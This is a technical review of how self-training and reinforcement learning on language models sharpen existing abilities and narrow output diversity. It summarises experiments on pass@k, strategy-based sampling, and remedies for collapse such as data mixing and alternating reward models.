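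Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, looked more directly for the cause of the plateau. They ran expert iteration on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using GSM8K and a similar set of word problems. In each round they sampled 96 solutions per question, removed the wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the rest. Accuracy levelled off after two rounds when the first samples came from a model already trained on human-written solutions, and after four or five when they came from the pretrained model.

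On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model that started from human solutions improved from 41% to 48% with expert iteration when it took the most probable token at every step. Its pass@96, the share of problems it solved at least once in 96 attempts, rose from 72% to 80%, compared with 77% for PPO. But the same model had a pass@96 of 76% after half as much training on the human solutions, so much of the apparent increase came from undoing the narrowing caused by the second half of that training.

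Havrilla and colleagues tried to improve the feedback by adding a reward model that predicted whether a solution would turn out right, and by rewarding correct intermediate steps. Neither changed the final accuracy of expert iteration or PPO by much. If the selector had been the limit, at least one of these should have helped. The researchers concluded that the models explored very little beyond the solutions they already knew, and that this was the main limit on further progress.

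In one of their experiments, however, the 13-billion-parameter model trained without any human solutions, and its pass@96 on GSM8K rose from 27% to 83%. The pretrained model could probably already do most of the necessary arithmetic but seldom wrote a usable solution. A plateau in pass@96 may therefore be typical only of models that can already present an answer in a usable form.

### Pass@1 against pass@k

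The strongest evidence that training mostly concentrates existing abilities comes from models that become better on their first attempt but worse over hundreds of attempts. For example, suppose a base policy solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 70% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, pass@1 rises to 42% and pass@256 falls to 60%. Expert iteration could produce this pattern if problems with no early successes add nothing to the training set, and training on the other problems makes the model less likely to try the approaches that the unsolved ones need.

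*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

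Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Among 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. For two AIME problems, they measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. Those solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write.

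Two attempted fixes helped only a little. One was to sample 32 responses per prompt during training instead of eight, which raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. The other was to raise the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every k, as one would expect if the limit was the range of solutions available for training.

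These models were trained by reinforcement learning, mostly GRPO. Expert iteration also learns only from the model's own samples, so it should face a similar limit, but the experiments don't test whether it does. Singh and colleagues found that three rounds of ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k they tried, though the improvement was usually largest at k = 1. Their result doesn't rule out a reversal at larger k.

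The main reply is that the training runs were too short. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) cites 2025 work by other researchers reporting that prolonged training can partly widen the set of problems a model can solve. Agents that take many steps may also have more room to learn something new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that these agents gained new abilities, but only on a small set of problems at the edge of what the base model could do.

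*KARL* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a search agent based on GLM 4.5 Air learned something beyond sharpening. After three iterations of reinforcement learning, one attempt by the trained agent was as good as the base model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the base model's best of 16. But sharpening alone could produce almost the same numbers. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 34%, one attempt by the trained agent is as good as eight by the base model, and two are as good as 16. Only a comparison with hundreds of attempts by the base model could tell the two explanations apart.

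Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. Yang limited the number of tokens in each comparison and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* measures whether the model answers before it runs out of tokens, and *reliability* measures whether a finished answer is right. *Reach* measures whether the trained model solves problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Problems that only the starting model solved count against reach, to correct for luck.

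When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting models had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. More sampling and a close reading of the solutions confirmed only five of them.

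Yang also found almost no relation between the number of training steps and a stricter measure of reach, with a rank correlation of 0.13. This weakens the argument that longer training extends reach, although the models also differed in their data and algorithms. The starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have left less to discover. Reinforcement learning seems to extend the range of problems a model can solve in some cases, but in most of these experiments the extension was small compared with the gain in first-attempt accuracy. Yang, like Yue and colleagues, compared only small and medium-sized models, so these results don't set a limit for the largest training runs.

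### Training on different strategies

Gurung and colleagues changed the sampling method but not the training method. They observed that independent samples often use the same strategy in slightly different words, so drawing more adds little. Raising the temperature changes individual tokens without necessarily changing the strategy. They therefore had the model choose several strategies before it wrote any solutions.

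They did this in two ways. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches to a problem and estimates a probability for each. In their own method, GROOT, the model draws a tree of the decisions involved, such as which algorithm and data structure to use, and then picks different paths through it. The rest of the procedure is the same for both:

1. A program puts each approach into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction.
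2. The model writes a full solution, reasoning as if it had thought of the approach itself.
3. The program discards any solution that mentions the instruction.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the original problem paired with the solution, leaving out the instruction.

This resembles the hints in STaR, but the hint comes from the model and doesn't contain the answer.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, and competitive programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 independent attempts. The training set contained 1,833 such problems. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of them and ordinary sampling solved 42. Gurung and colleagues estimate that ordinary sampling would need about 26 samples per problem to match GROOT, even at a higher temperature.

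After one round of fine-tuning on each set of solutions, they tested the models on equally difficult problems from two other benchmarks. These are the average percentages solved:

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Independent, 4 per problem, correct only | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Independent, 64 per problem, correct only | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
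| Independent, 64 per problem, higher temperature, correct only | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| GROOT, 4 per problem, correct only | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| GROOT, 4 per problem, incorrect only | 1.1 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 per problem, correct only | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 per problem, incorrect only | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

The size of the training set doesn't explain the difference. GROOT produced 220 correct solutions and Verbalized Sampling 194, while drawing 64 independent samples produced 749.

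The most surprising result is that models trained only on programs that failed their tests did much better than models trained on correct independent samples. The selector can't have caused this improvement, since it kept only failures. Fine-tuning probably taught the model to begin with a wider range of strategies, some of which it could carry out successfully on other problems. Training on correct solutions still gave better results with both methods.

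Asking a model for several approaches may help because coverage depends on the prompt. Suppose a model chooses the right algorithm for a problem once in 5,000 attempts, and then writes a working program 5% of the time, so it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If it lists that algorithm when asked for four different approaches, it succeeds once in 20 attempts when the prompt includes the algorithm. Fine-tuning on the working programs, with the algorithm removed from the prompt, then makes the model more likely to choose that algorithm when it sees only the problem.

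The model's own varied solutions were also better training data than ordinary samples from a teacher with 235 billion parameters. With a longer output limit, training on the teacher's samples gave a pass@8 of 4.5%, compared with 9.3% for GROOT and 10.6% for Verbalized Sampling. The approach also worked on a task with no right answer, planning about the next 200 words of a novel. A plan counted as good if it made the real text at least 15% easier to predict, as measured by perplexity. With 32 attempts, the base model found a good plan for 2.0% of passages, compared with 2.1% for the model trained on independent samples and 4.1% for the one trained with Verbalized Sampling.

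Gurung and colleagues then used the fine-tuned coding models as starting points for reinforcement learning. Final pass@64 on the difficult held-out problems was 18.0% when they started from the GROOT model, 16.0% from the Verbalized Sampling model and 11.4% from the base model. Starting from the model trained on four independent samples gave 10.9%, slightly below the base model. In a repeat with Nemotron 3 Nano, another 4-billion-parameter model, strategic sampling again produced better models before reinforcement learning, but its main benefit was faster learning. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on independent samples had caught up, with a pass@64 of 33.3% compared with 33.6% for Verbalized Sampling and 31.0% for GROOT.

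Across all the problems in the two held-out benchmarks, including the easy ones, Qwen's pass@1 fell slightly, from 21.8% to 20.6% with GROOT and 20.9% with Verbalized Sampling, while its pass@64 rose from 34.3% to 40.9% and 42.0% respectively. Yue and colleagues found roughly the reverse for reinforcement learning.

### Weighing the remedies

The following remedies don't help if the selector can't pick out a better response. In that case, the developer needs a better selector or new judgements.

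*Larger n* is the easiest remedy. It works well for responses that are only moderately rare. Going from four candidates to 64 raises the chance that a one-in-100 response appears from 4% to 47%, but the chance for a one-in-a-million response is still below 0.01%. Large increases in n have had modest effects on the trained model. In experiments by Havrilla and colleagues, cutting the number of samples per question from 96 to four meant more rounds but far fewer samples in total, and lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. A sensible compromise is to start with a small n and use the remaining samples on prompts that have not yet produced a success. Raising the temperature also helps up to a point. In experiments by Gurung and colleagues, four independent samples per problem solved 42 training problems at the standard temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and only 34 at 2.5.

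*Harder prompts* restore differences in reward when most candidates already pass, but only if the model can still solve them occasionally. With four candidates, a problem with a 50% pass rate is about 11 times as likely as one with a 2% pass rate to produce both passes and failures. In experiments by Gurung and colleagues, difficulty alone was not enough. They trained every model only on hard problems, and with four independent samples per problem, held-out pass@8 rose only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

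*Hints* make rare successes easier to sample, but the model may learn to rely on them or, as in the early tests by Singh and colleagues, reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yang examined QuestA and KnowRL, two released training methods that use hints, and found that they added at most 1.8 percentage points of reach. In a separate small experiment, Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. This changed the model during training but brought no clear advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems given without the setup. The success rate on a problem rose only after the model had sampled at least one success on it.

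Of the four methods, *sampling by strategy* has the best evidence when the wanted response is rare. It also takes fairly little extra compute, since the planning step adds about 25% to the compute needed to sample four solutions. But the results come from a single round of fine-tuning on two small models, so it isn't clear whether the gains would continue over several rounds. Doubling the number of samples per problem from four to eight changed held-out pass@64 by less than two percentage points in the Qwen experiments. The method also works only if the model can name a workable strategy and carry it out at least occasionally. On the problems rated hard in OJBench, one of the two held-out benchmarks, the base model's pass@64 was 2.0%, and training with GROOT raised it only to 2.4%.

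## Collapse: how the outputs narrow

Sampling by strategy helps because a model's ordinary samples resemble each other, and repeated selection tends to make them more alike. For an idealised loop, we can calculate exactly how much the outputs narrow.

In their Theorem 2.1, Ferbach and colleagues assume that every round trains only on selected samples and imitates them perfectly. The policy then converges to the base policy restricted to its highest-reward responses. A response x with the top reward ends up with the probability

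p₀(x) ÷ (total base probability of all top-reward responses)

and every other response ends up with zero. The only requirement is that this total is above zero to begin with.

Equally good responses keep their relative shares, as they do under a pass/fail filter. Suppose C in the A/B/C example is two equally good answers, with base probabilities of 0.75% and 0.25%. After four rounds of best-of-four, their probabilities are 69% and 23%, and with more rounds they approach 75% and 25%.

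### Why practice narrows further

Real training sets contain only a few picks per prompt, so the share of each kind of response drifts by chance. Suppose a model answers a question with a table half the time and a paragraph the other half, and the selector is equally likely to pick either. If the developer keeps one pick, the training data for that prompt contains only a table or only a paragraph. A model that reproduced this data exactly would lose the other form after one round, and later rounds could not recover it because the model would never sample it.

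More picks slow the drift without stopping it. If the model reproduces the shares among m picks exactly, the chance that two fresh answers differ in form shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/m per round. Geneticists use the same formula for the random loss of gene variants in small populations. Starting from 50%, that chance becomes:

| Picks per prompt | After 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
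|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| 16 | 47% | 41% | 36% | 26% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 49% | 48% | 45% |

With four picks, one of the two forms has disappeared for 13% of prompts after the first round, 50% after the third and 72% after the fifth.

This is a worst case, because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. Over a thousand prompts with one pick each, the share of tables typically differs from 50% by only 1.6 percentage points, so a general habit drifts slowly. Drift matters most when the model trains on the same prompts for many rounds and learns each prompt's data separately.

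Tiny differences in reward also break what would otherwise be ties. If the selector always scores responses with tables 0.001 higher, strict best-of-four raises their share from 50% to 94% in one round and to 99.998% in two. The size of the gap makes no difference, because best-of-four uses only the order of the rewards. Most reward models give nearly every response a slightly different score, so the set of top-reward responses in Theorem 2.1 may contain only one response per prompt. A noisy chooser amplifies small differences much more slowly. With the choice formula that Ferbach and colleagues use, even with a reward gap of 0.01, it would take about 69 rounds to go from an even split to two to one.

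Common correct answers crowd out rare ones even when the selector treats them equally. If 5% of a model's correct solutions use geometry and the rest use algebra, a developer who keeps four correct solutions per problem gets no geometric solution for 81% of problems.

The sampling temperature can narrow the outputs even without selection. A model that assigns two answers probabilities of 80% and 20% produces them 88% and 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. If the developer trains the model on those samples and samples at 0.7 again, the more common answer rises to 94%, and then to 98% in the third round. This narrowing adds to the fall in entropy from training only on correct answers.

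### Wording, strategies and topics

A model can lose variety at different levels. It may repeat the same phrases, solve every problem by the same method, or set every story by the sea. A measure of variety at one level can miss a loss at another.

| What narrows | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Distinct-n | Different n-word sequences as a share of all n-word sequences |
| Wording | Self-BLEU | Overlap in word sequences between each output and the others, so a high score means repetition |
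| Meaning, often including strategy | Embedding distance | Average distance between numerical representations of the outputs' meanings |
| Meaning, often including strategy | Vendi score | Effective number of dissimilar outputs, from 1 if all are alike up to the number sampled |
| Strategies | Strategy count | Number of different labelled methods among the samples |
| Strategies that solve new problems | Slope of pass@k | How much extra attempts raise the chance of success |
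| Topics | Entropy of topic shares | How evenly the outputs spread over labelled topics |

A developer has to pool outputs from many prompts to detect a loss of topics. Sixteen answers to one story prompt might differ a lot even if the model reuses the same few settings across all story prompts.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used several of these measures to find the stage of training at which variety disappears. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released it after every stage, and drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The "Think" versions first learned from reasoning written by two other models, and the "Instruct" versions learned from a broader mixture. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model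 to reinforcement learning. These are the changes in embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's value:

| Versions | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed very different amounts of variety depending on the training that came before it. It removed little from the Think versions, which had little left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large early loss to the narrow source of the training text. The comparison with the Instruct versions is imperfect, though, because they started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning.

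On story prompts, a distinct-n score adjusted for length rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied words but were much more similar to each other, so a developer who measured only wording would have concluded that variety had increased.

RL-Zero is the closest of the three to expert iteration, because the model learns only from its own samples. Its 93% is only weakly encouraging, because these versions improved very little, and a model that has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

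Narrowing also reduces the value of extra samples. Taking the majority answer of 16 samples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4, partly because a model at 93% has less room to improve. On HumanEval, which gives a fairer comparison, Think solved more problems than Instruct in one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer in 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%).

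### Feedback that favours the common answer

In theory, selection does not favour one answer over another that is equally good, but some related methods do. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a form of on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher. A copy of the model is given one correct sample, the *demonstration*, and scores every token of the other samples. Answers that resemble the demonstration get higher scores, and the demonstration is more likely to be a common answer than a rare one.

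They derive the policy that this training aims for, assuming a fixed teacher and a penalty of weight β for moving away from the base policy p₀. It is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(average of log(p₀(y | demonstration) ÷ p₀(y)) ÷ (1 + β))

The ratio inside the logarithm measures how much more likely y becomes once the model has seen the demonstration. Suppose a model uses algebra in 70% of its correct solutions and geometry in 30%, and seeing a demonstration multiplies the odds of the method it demonstrates by four. With β at zero, algebra's odds of 7 to 3 rise by a factor of 4^0.7 ÷ 4^0.3, or 1.74, which raises its share to 80%. If the updated model then becomes the teacher, the next target is 90%. Under reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty, the target would stay at 70 to 30.

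Nicolicioiu and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with 100 possible actions, in which two separate groups of 25 earned the same reward. GRPO kept both groups whenever there was any penalty for moving away from the base policy. Self-distillation settled on whichever group was slightly more likely under the base policy, at every penalty strength they tried.

They also trained two language models on multiple-choice science questions in four subjects. The table gives the average scores:

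| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Using three demonstrations per sample hardly changed pass@16. In another task, models had to find a path through a graph in which each route went through a different category, such as birds or fruits. The number of categories among 64 samples is an exact measure of strategy diversity, and self-distillation had the lowest count. It also failed almost completely on a test that removed some of the easy routes. Varied demonstrations from other models didn't fix this.

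Average entropy per token, which many researchers use to monitor collapse, was misleading in both tasks. On the science questions, it was higher for self-distillation than for GRPO, even though extra samples from the self-distilled models solved fewer new problems. On the graphs, it did not distinguish ordinary GRPO from a version rewarded for variety, which explored many more categories.

Plain expert iteration has no such teacher, and it weights every selected response equally. But a selector that compares candidates with a single reference answer could produce the same bias, because it would give lower scores to correct answers that take a different approach.

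*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated training on pairwise preferences. It mainly studies identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method similar to DPO. In each round, judges compare sampled responses, and training raises the probability of those that tend to win while keeping the new policy close to a reference policy. The developer can keep the reference fixed or replace it with the latest model.

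If the preferences form a consistent ranking and the latest model always becomes the reference, then after some point the policy's entropy falls every round, and all the probability ends up on the top response. Theorem 2.1 of Ferbach and colleagues gives the same result when only one response has the top reward. A partly fixed reference prevents total collapse, but larger updates bring the policy closer to it.

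Preferences can also form a cycle, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when people with different tastes vote. The policy may then keep moving from one favourite to the next. For three responses and a uniform starting policy, Chen and colleagues prove that an even split is unstable if

α² + a²β²λ² ÷ 3 > 1

Here α is how closely the reference follows the latest model, from 0 to 1, and λ is the share of compared responses that come from that model. β is the size of the update, and a is how far the preference probabilities are from 50%. If judges prefer each winner 80% of the time, every compared response comes from the latest model, and α is 0.5, then the policy oscillates once β exceeds 5. If α is 1, any cycle with on-policy samples makes the policy oscillate. A developer who measured variety after a single round could mistake one phase of the oscillation for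 a settled preference.

Chen and colleagues simulated these updates, without training a language model, on preferences built from human ratings of four responses per prompt. They found both collapse and oscillation. For each comparison they chose a random quality, such as correctness or verbosity, which created some of the cyclic preferences. Even so, only 118 of the 5,042 cases were cyclic. Cycles can't arise with a fixed reward model, because ranking responses by a single score is always consistent.

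### Collapse without a selector

Researchers also use "model collapse" for what happens when models train on unselected synthetic text. The outputs can look similar to those of expert iteration, but the causes differ. Without selection, each generation inherits the sampling errors of the one before, rare forms disappear when a sample happens to miss them, and nothing removes mistakes, so quality usually falls. Expert iteration narrows the model towards whatever earns a high reward, and measured quality can rise throughout.

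Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own unselected text for nine generations. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, a 13,000-word text from the last generation had 24% fewer distinct words than one from the starting model, but the remaining words were used more evenly. The chance that two words drawn at random would match nearly halved, mainly because "the" and other very common words became less frequent. This raised *collision entropy*, which is higher when such a match is less likely, by 0.91 bits.

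The model also got worse at predicting real text, and its perplexity rose by a factor of 3.8. Distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU hardly changed, so anyone tracking only those metrics would have missed the problem.

Temperature made a large difference. In longer texts, the number of distinct words fell by 95% when the training samples were drawn at temperature 0.7 and by 43% at temperature 1. At 1.25 it rose by 172%, but the model became 45 times worse at predicting real text, so the added variety was not an improvement.

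Self-training without selection can still help for a while, as *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) proves for linear regression. Each new model learns from the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs. If there are twice as many parameters as data points, and the signal lies in a direction where the inputs vary 25 times as much as elsewhere, each round halves the noise left over from the original data and keeps about 96% of the signal. Early rounds remove more noise than signal, but later ones mostly remove signal, so the error falls and then rises. This setup is much simpler than a language model with a selector, but it shows that improvement in the first rounds is poor evidence that further rounds are safe.

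### Mixing in other data

A fixed supply of text from people or the base policy prevents total collapse. If selected samples make up a fraction w of each training set and reference text makes up the rest, a model that imitates the mixture perfectly always gives every response at least 1 − w times its reference probability. Ferbach and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.3 that the average reward still rises above its starting level. In every later round, the average of exp(r) exceeds the reference average by at least

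w(1 − w)² × (K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) ÷ exp(r_max)

with K candidates and the variance measured on the reference policy. In the A/B/C example with four candidates and w at one third, this guarantees a gain of only 0.01, although the actual gain in the first round is about 0.07.

The drawback is that bad responses also keep a minimum probability. With w at one third, A never falls below 60% and C never rises above 34%, however many rounds follow. Smaller values of w limit the change more. With four candidates and w at 20%, the divergence from the reference never exceeds 1.39 nats.

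Ferbach and colleagues tested the mixture on an image generator, rewarding images that a classifier could label confidently, whatever object they showed. When the generator trained only on selected images, some kinds of object still became much more common than others, presumably because they were easier to label. When two thirds of the training set was real images, the shares stayed roughly equal and the reward rose before levelling off.

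Srivastava's results for text are consistent with this. Of four runs with different samplers and data, the one that degraded least had a training set with 10% real text. It degraded less than a run that used the same sampler without real text, but it also trained for more steps, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.

Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic about outside data, arguing that it can't fundamentally prevent concentration. But their method uses outside responses only as opponents in comparisons and doesn't train the model to reproduce them, so they don't guarantee a minimum level of variety. A developer who wants to preserve variety with outside data should train the model on the text itself.

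### Alternating selectors

A developer can also change the selector from one pick to the next. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that uses one reward for a fraction q of the picks and another for the rest. Averaging the two rewards would produce a single ranking, and the loop would again converge on its top responses. Using them for separate picks keeps the responses that score highest on each reward among the model's outputs.

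How well this works depends on how much the tastes differ. Let Δ be how much lower each reward is for the other's favourites than for its own. If the loop settles, and responses outside the two groups of favourites die out, the share of the first reward's favourites lies between

(q − κ) ÷ (1 − κ) and q ÷ (1 − κ), where κ is roughly exp(−Δ)

If the two rewards are used equally often and Δ is 3, that share must be between 47% and 53%. If Δ is 1, it can be anywhere from 21% to 79%. If Δ is below about 0.7, there is no guarantee that both groups survive. In simulations with tastes that were too close together, the model converged on a compromise between them.

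Falahati and colleagues trained an image generator for 25 rounds with up to five classifier rewards, each favouring one kind of object. With one reward, the entropy of the distribution of kinds was 0.03 nats, so nearly every image showed the same kind. The entropy rose to 1.10 with two rewards, 1.36 with three, 1.67 with four and 1.69 with five. Image quality also improved as they added rewards.

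Using two rewards for unequal shares of the picks worked much less well than expected from the theory. When one reward was used for 30% of the picks, a 30 to 70 split in the outputs would have had an entropy of 0.61 nats. The measured entropy was 0.04 nats, so the less frequent preference had almost disappeared. At 40%, the entropy was 0.79 nats. A minority preference may therefore need a larger share of the picks than its share of users, at least in this kind of training.

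The language experiment ran for 30 rounds on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 500 responses per round. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. Selecting for either one alone made the other worse, while alternating between them kept both at competitive levels. Distinct-2 ended at about 0.60 with alternation, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for a single reward. Alternation therefore left the wording clearly more varied, but the Olmo results show that varied wording is weak evidence of varied ideas or strategies.

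Variety in a given quality also lasts only if some selector supports it. In another image experiment, selection alternated between two reward models, and a third, which scored aesthetic quality, was not used. The generator's images became about as uniform in aesthetic score as when a single reward model was used for every selection. Using fewer candidates does not replace such a selector. In a small simulation, variety declined more gradually with 16 or 32 candidates than with 256, but the reward also improved more slowly.

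### Duplicates, penalties and restarts

Removing duplicates helps keep rare correct answers from being crowded out. In the geometry example, 16 correct solutions include at least one geometric solution for 56% of problems. If the developer keeps one solution per method, geometry makes up about 36% of the training set, compared with 5% otherwise. The developer needs a way to recognise duplicates, such as the lists of equations that Yuan and colleagues compared. Removing duplicates also gives extra weight to any unusual bad argument that reaches the right answer. None of the 2026 studies above tested its effect on variety, so the case for it rests mostly on this arithmetic.

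A penalty on KL divergence has better support. In theory, it preserves the relative probabilities of equally good responses, and the simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues agrees with this for GRPO. But if earlier fine-tuning has already narrowed the reference policy, staying close to it keeps the outputs narrow. This may be why Karouzos and colleagues suggest removing the penalty after such fine-tuning, though the Think versions regained only four percentage points of variety during reinforcement learning without it. If the reference moves with the latest model, the penalty only slows each step, and Chen and colleagues prove complete collapse in this case.

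Restarting each round from the base policy should also keep some of that policy's variety, because fine-tuning rarely copies the selected distribution perfectly. But the selected samples come from the latest model, which has already narrowed, so a restart doesn't bring lost strategies back into the training set. Adding older samples or deliberately training on different strategies would address that more directly. None of these studies tested either restarts or removing duplicates as a way to preserve variety.

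### When narrowing is wanted

Some narrowing is the purpose of training, since removing wrong answers also reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers by measuring embedding distance again on correct outputs only. In tests of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct outputs. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems, and less than 10% for another, HumanEval, where most of the loss therefore came from removing wrong programs.

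A developer who needs one dependable answer to a calculation or a routine coding task can accept narrowing, even among correct outputs. Narrowing does more harm if the developer plans to sample many attempts or run further rounds, because selection only helps when the candidates differ. It can also make a mistake that the outputs share harder to correct. On questions about common misconceptions, taking the majority of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer for every Olmo model.

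Narrowing is harder to judge for stories and contested questions. A language-model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Each reader gets a better story, but it is similar to the ones other readers get for the same request. On prompts about values and controversial subjects, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. Embedding distance doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared, so a developer who wants to keep particular ones would have to label and count them.
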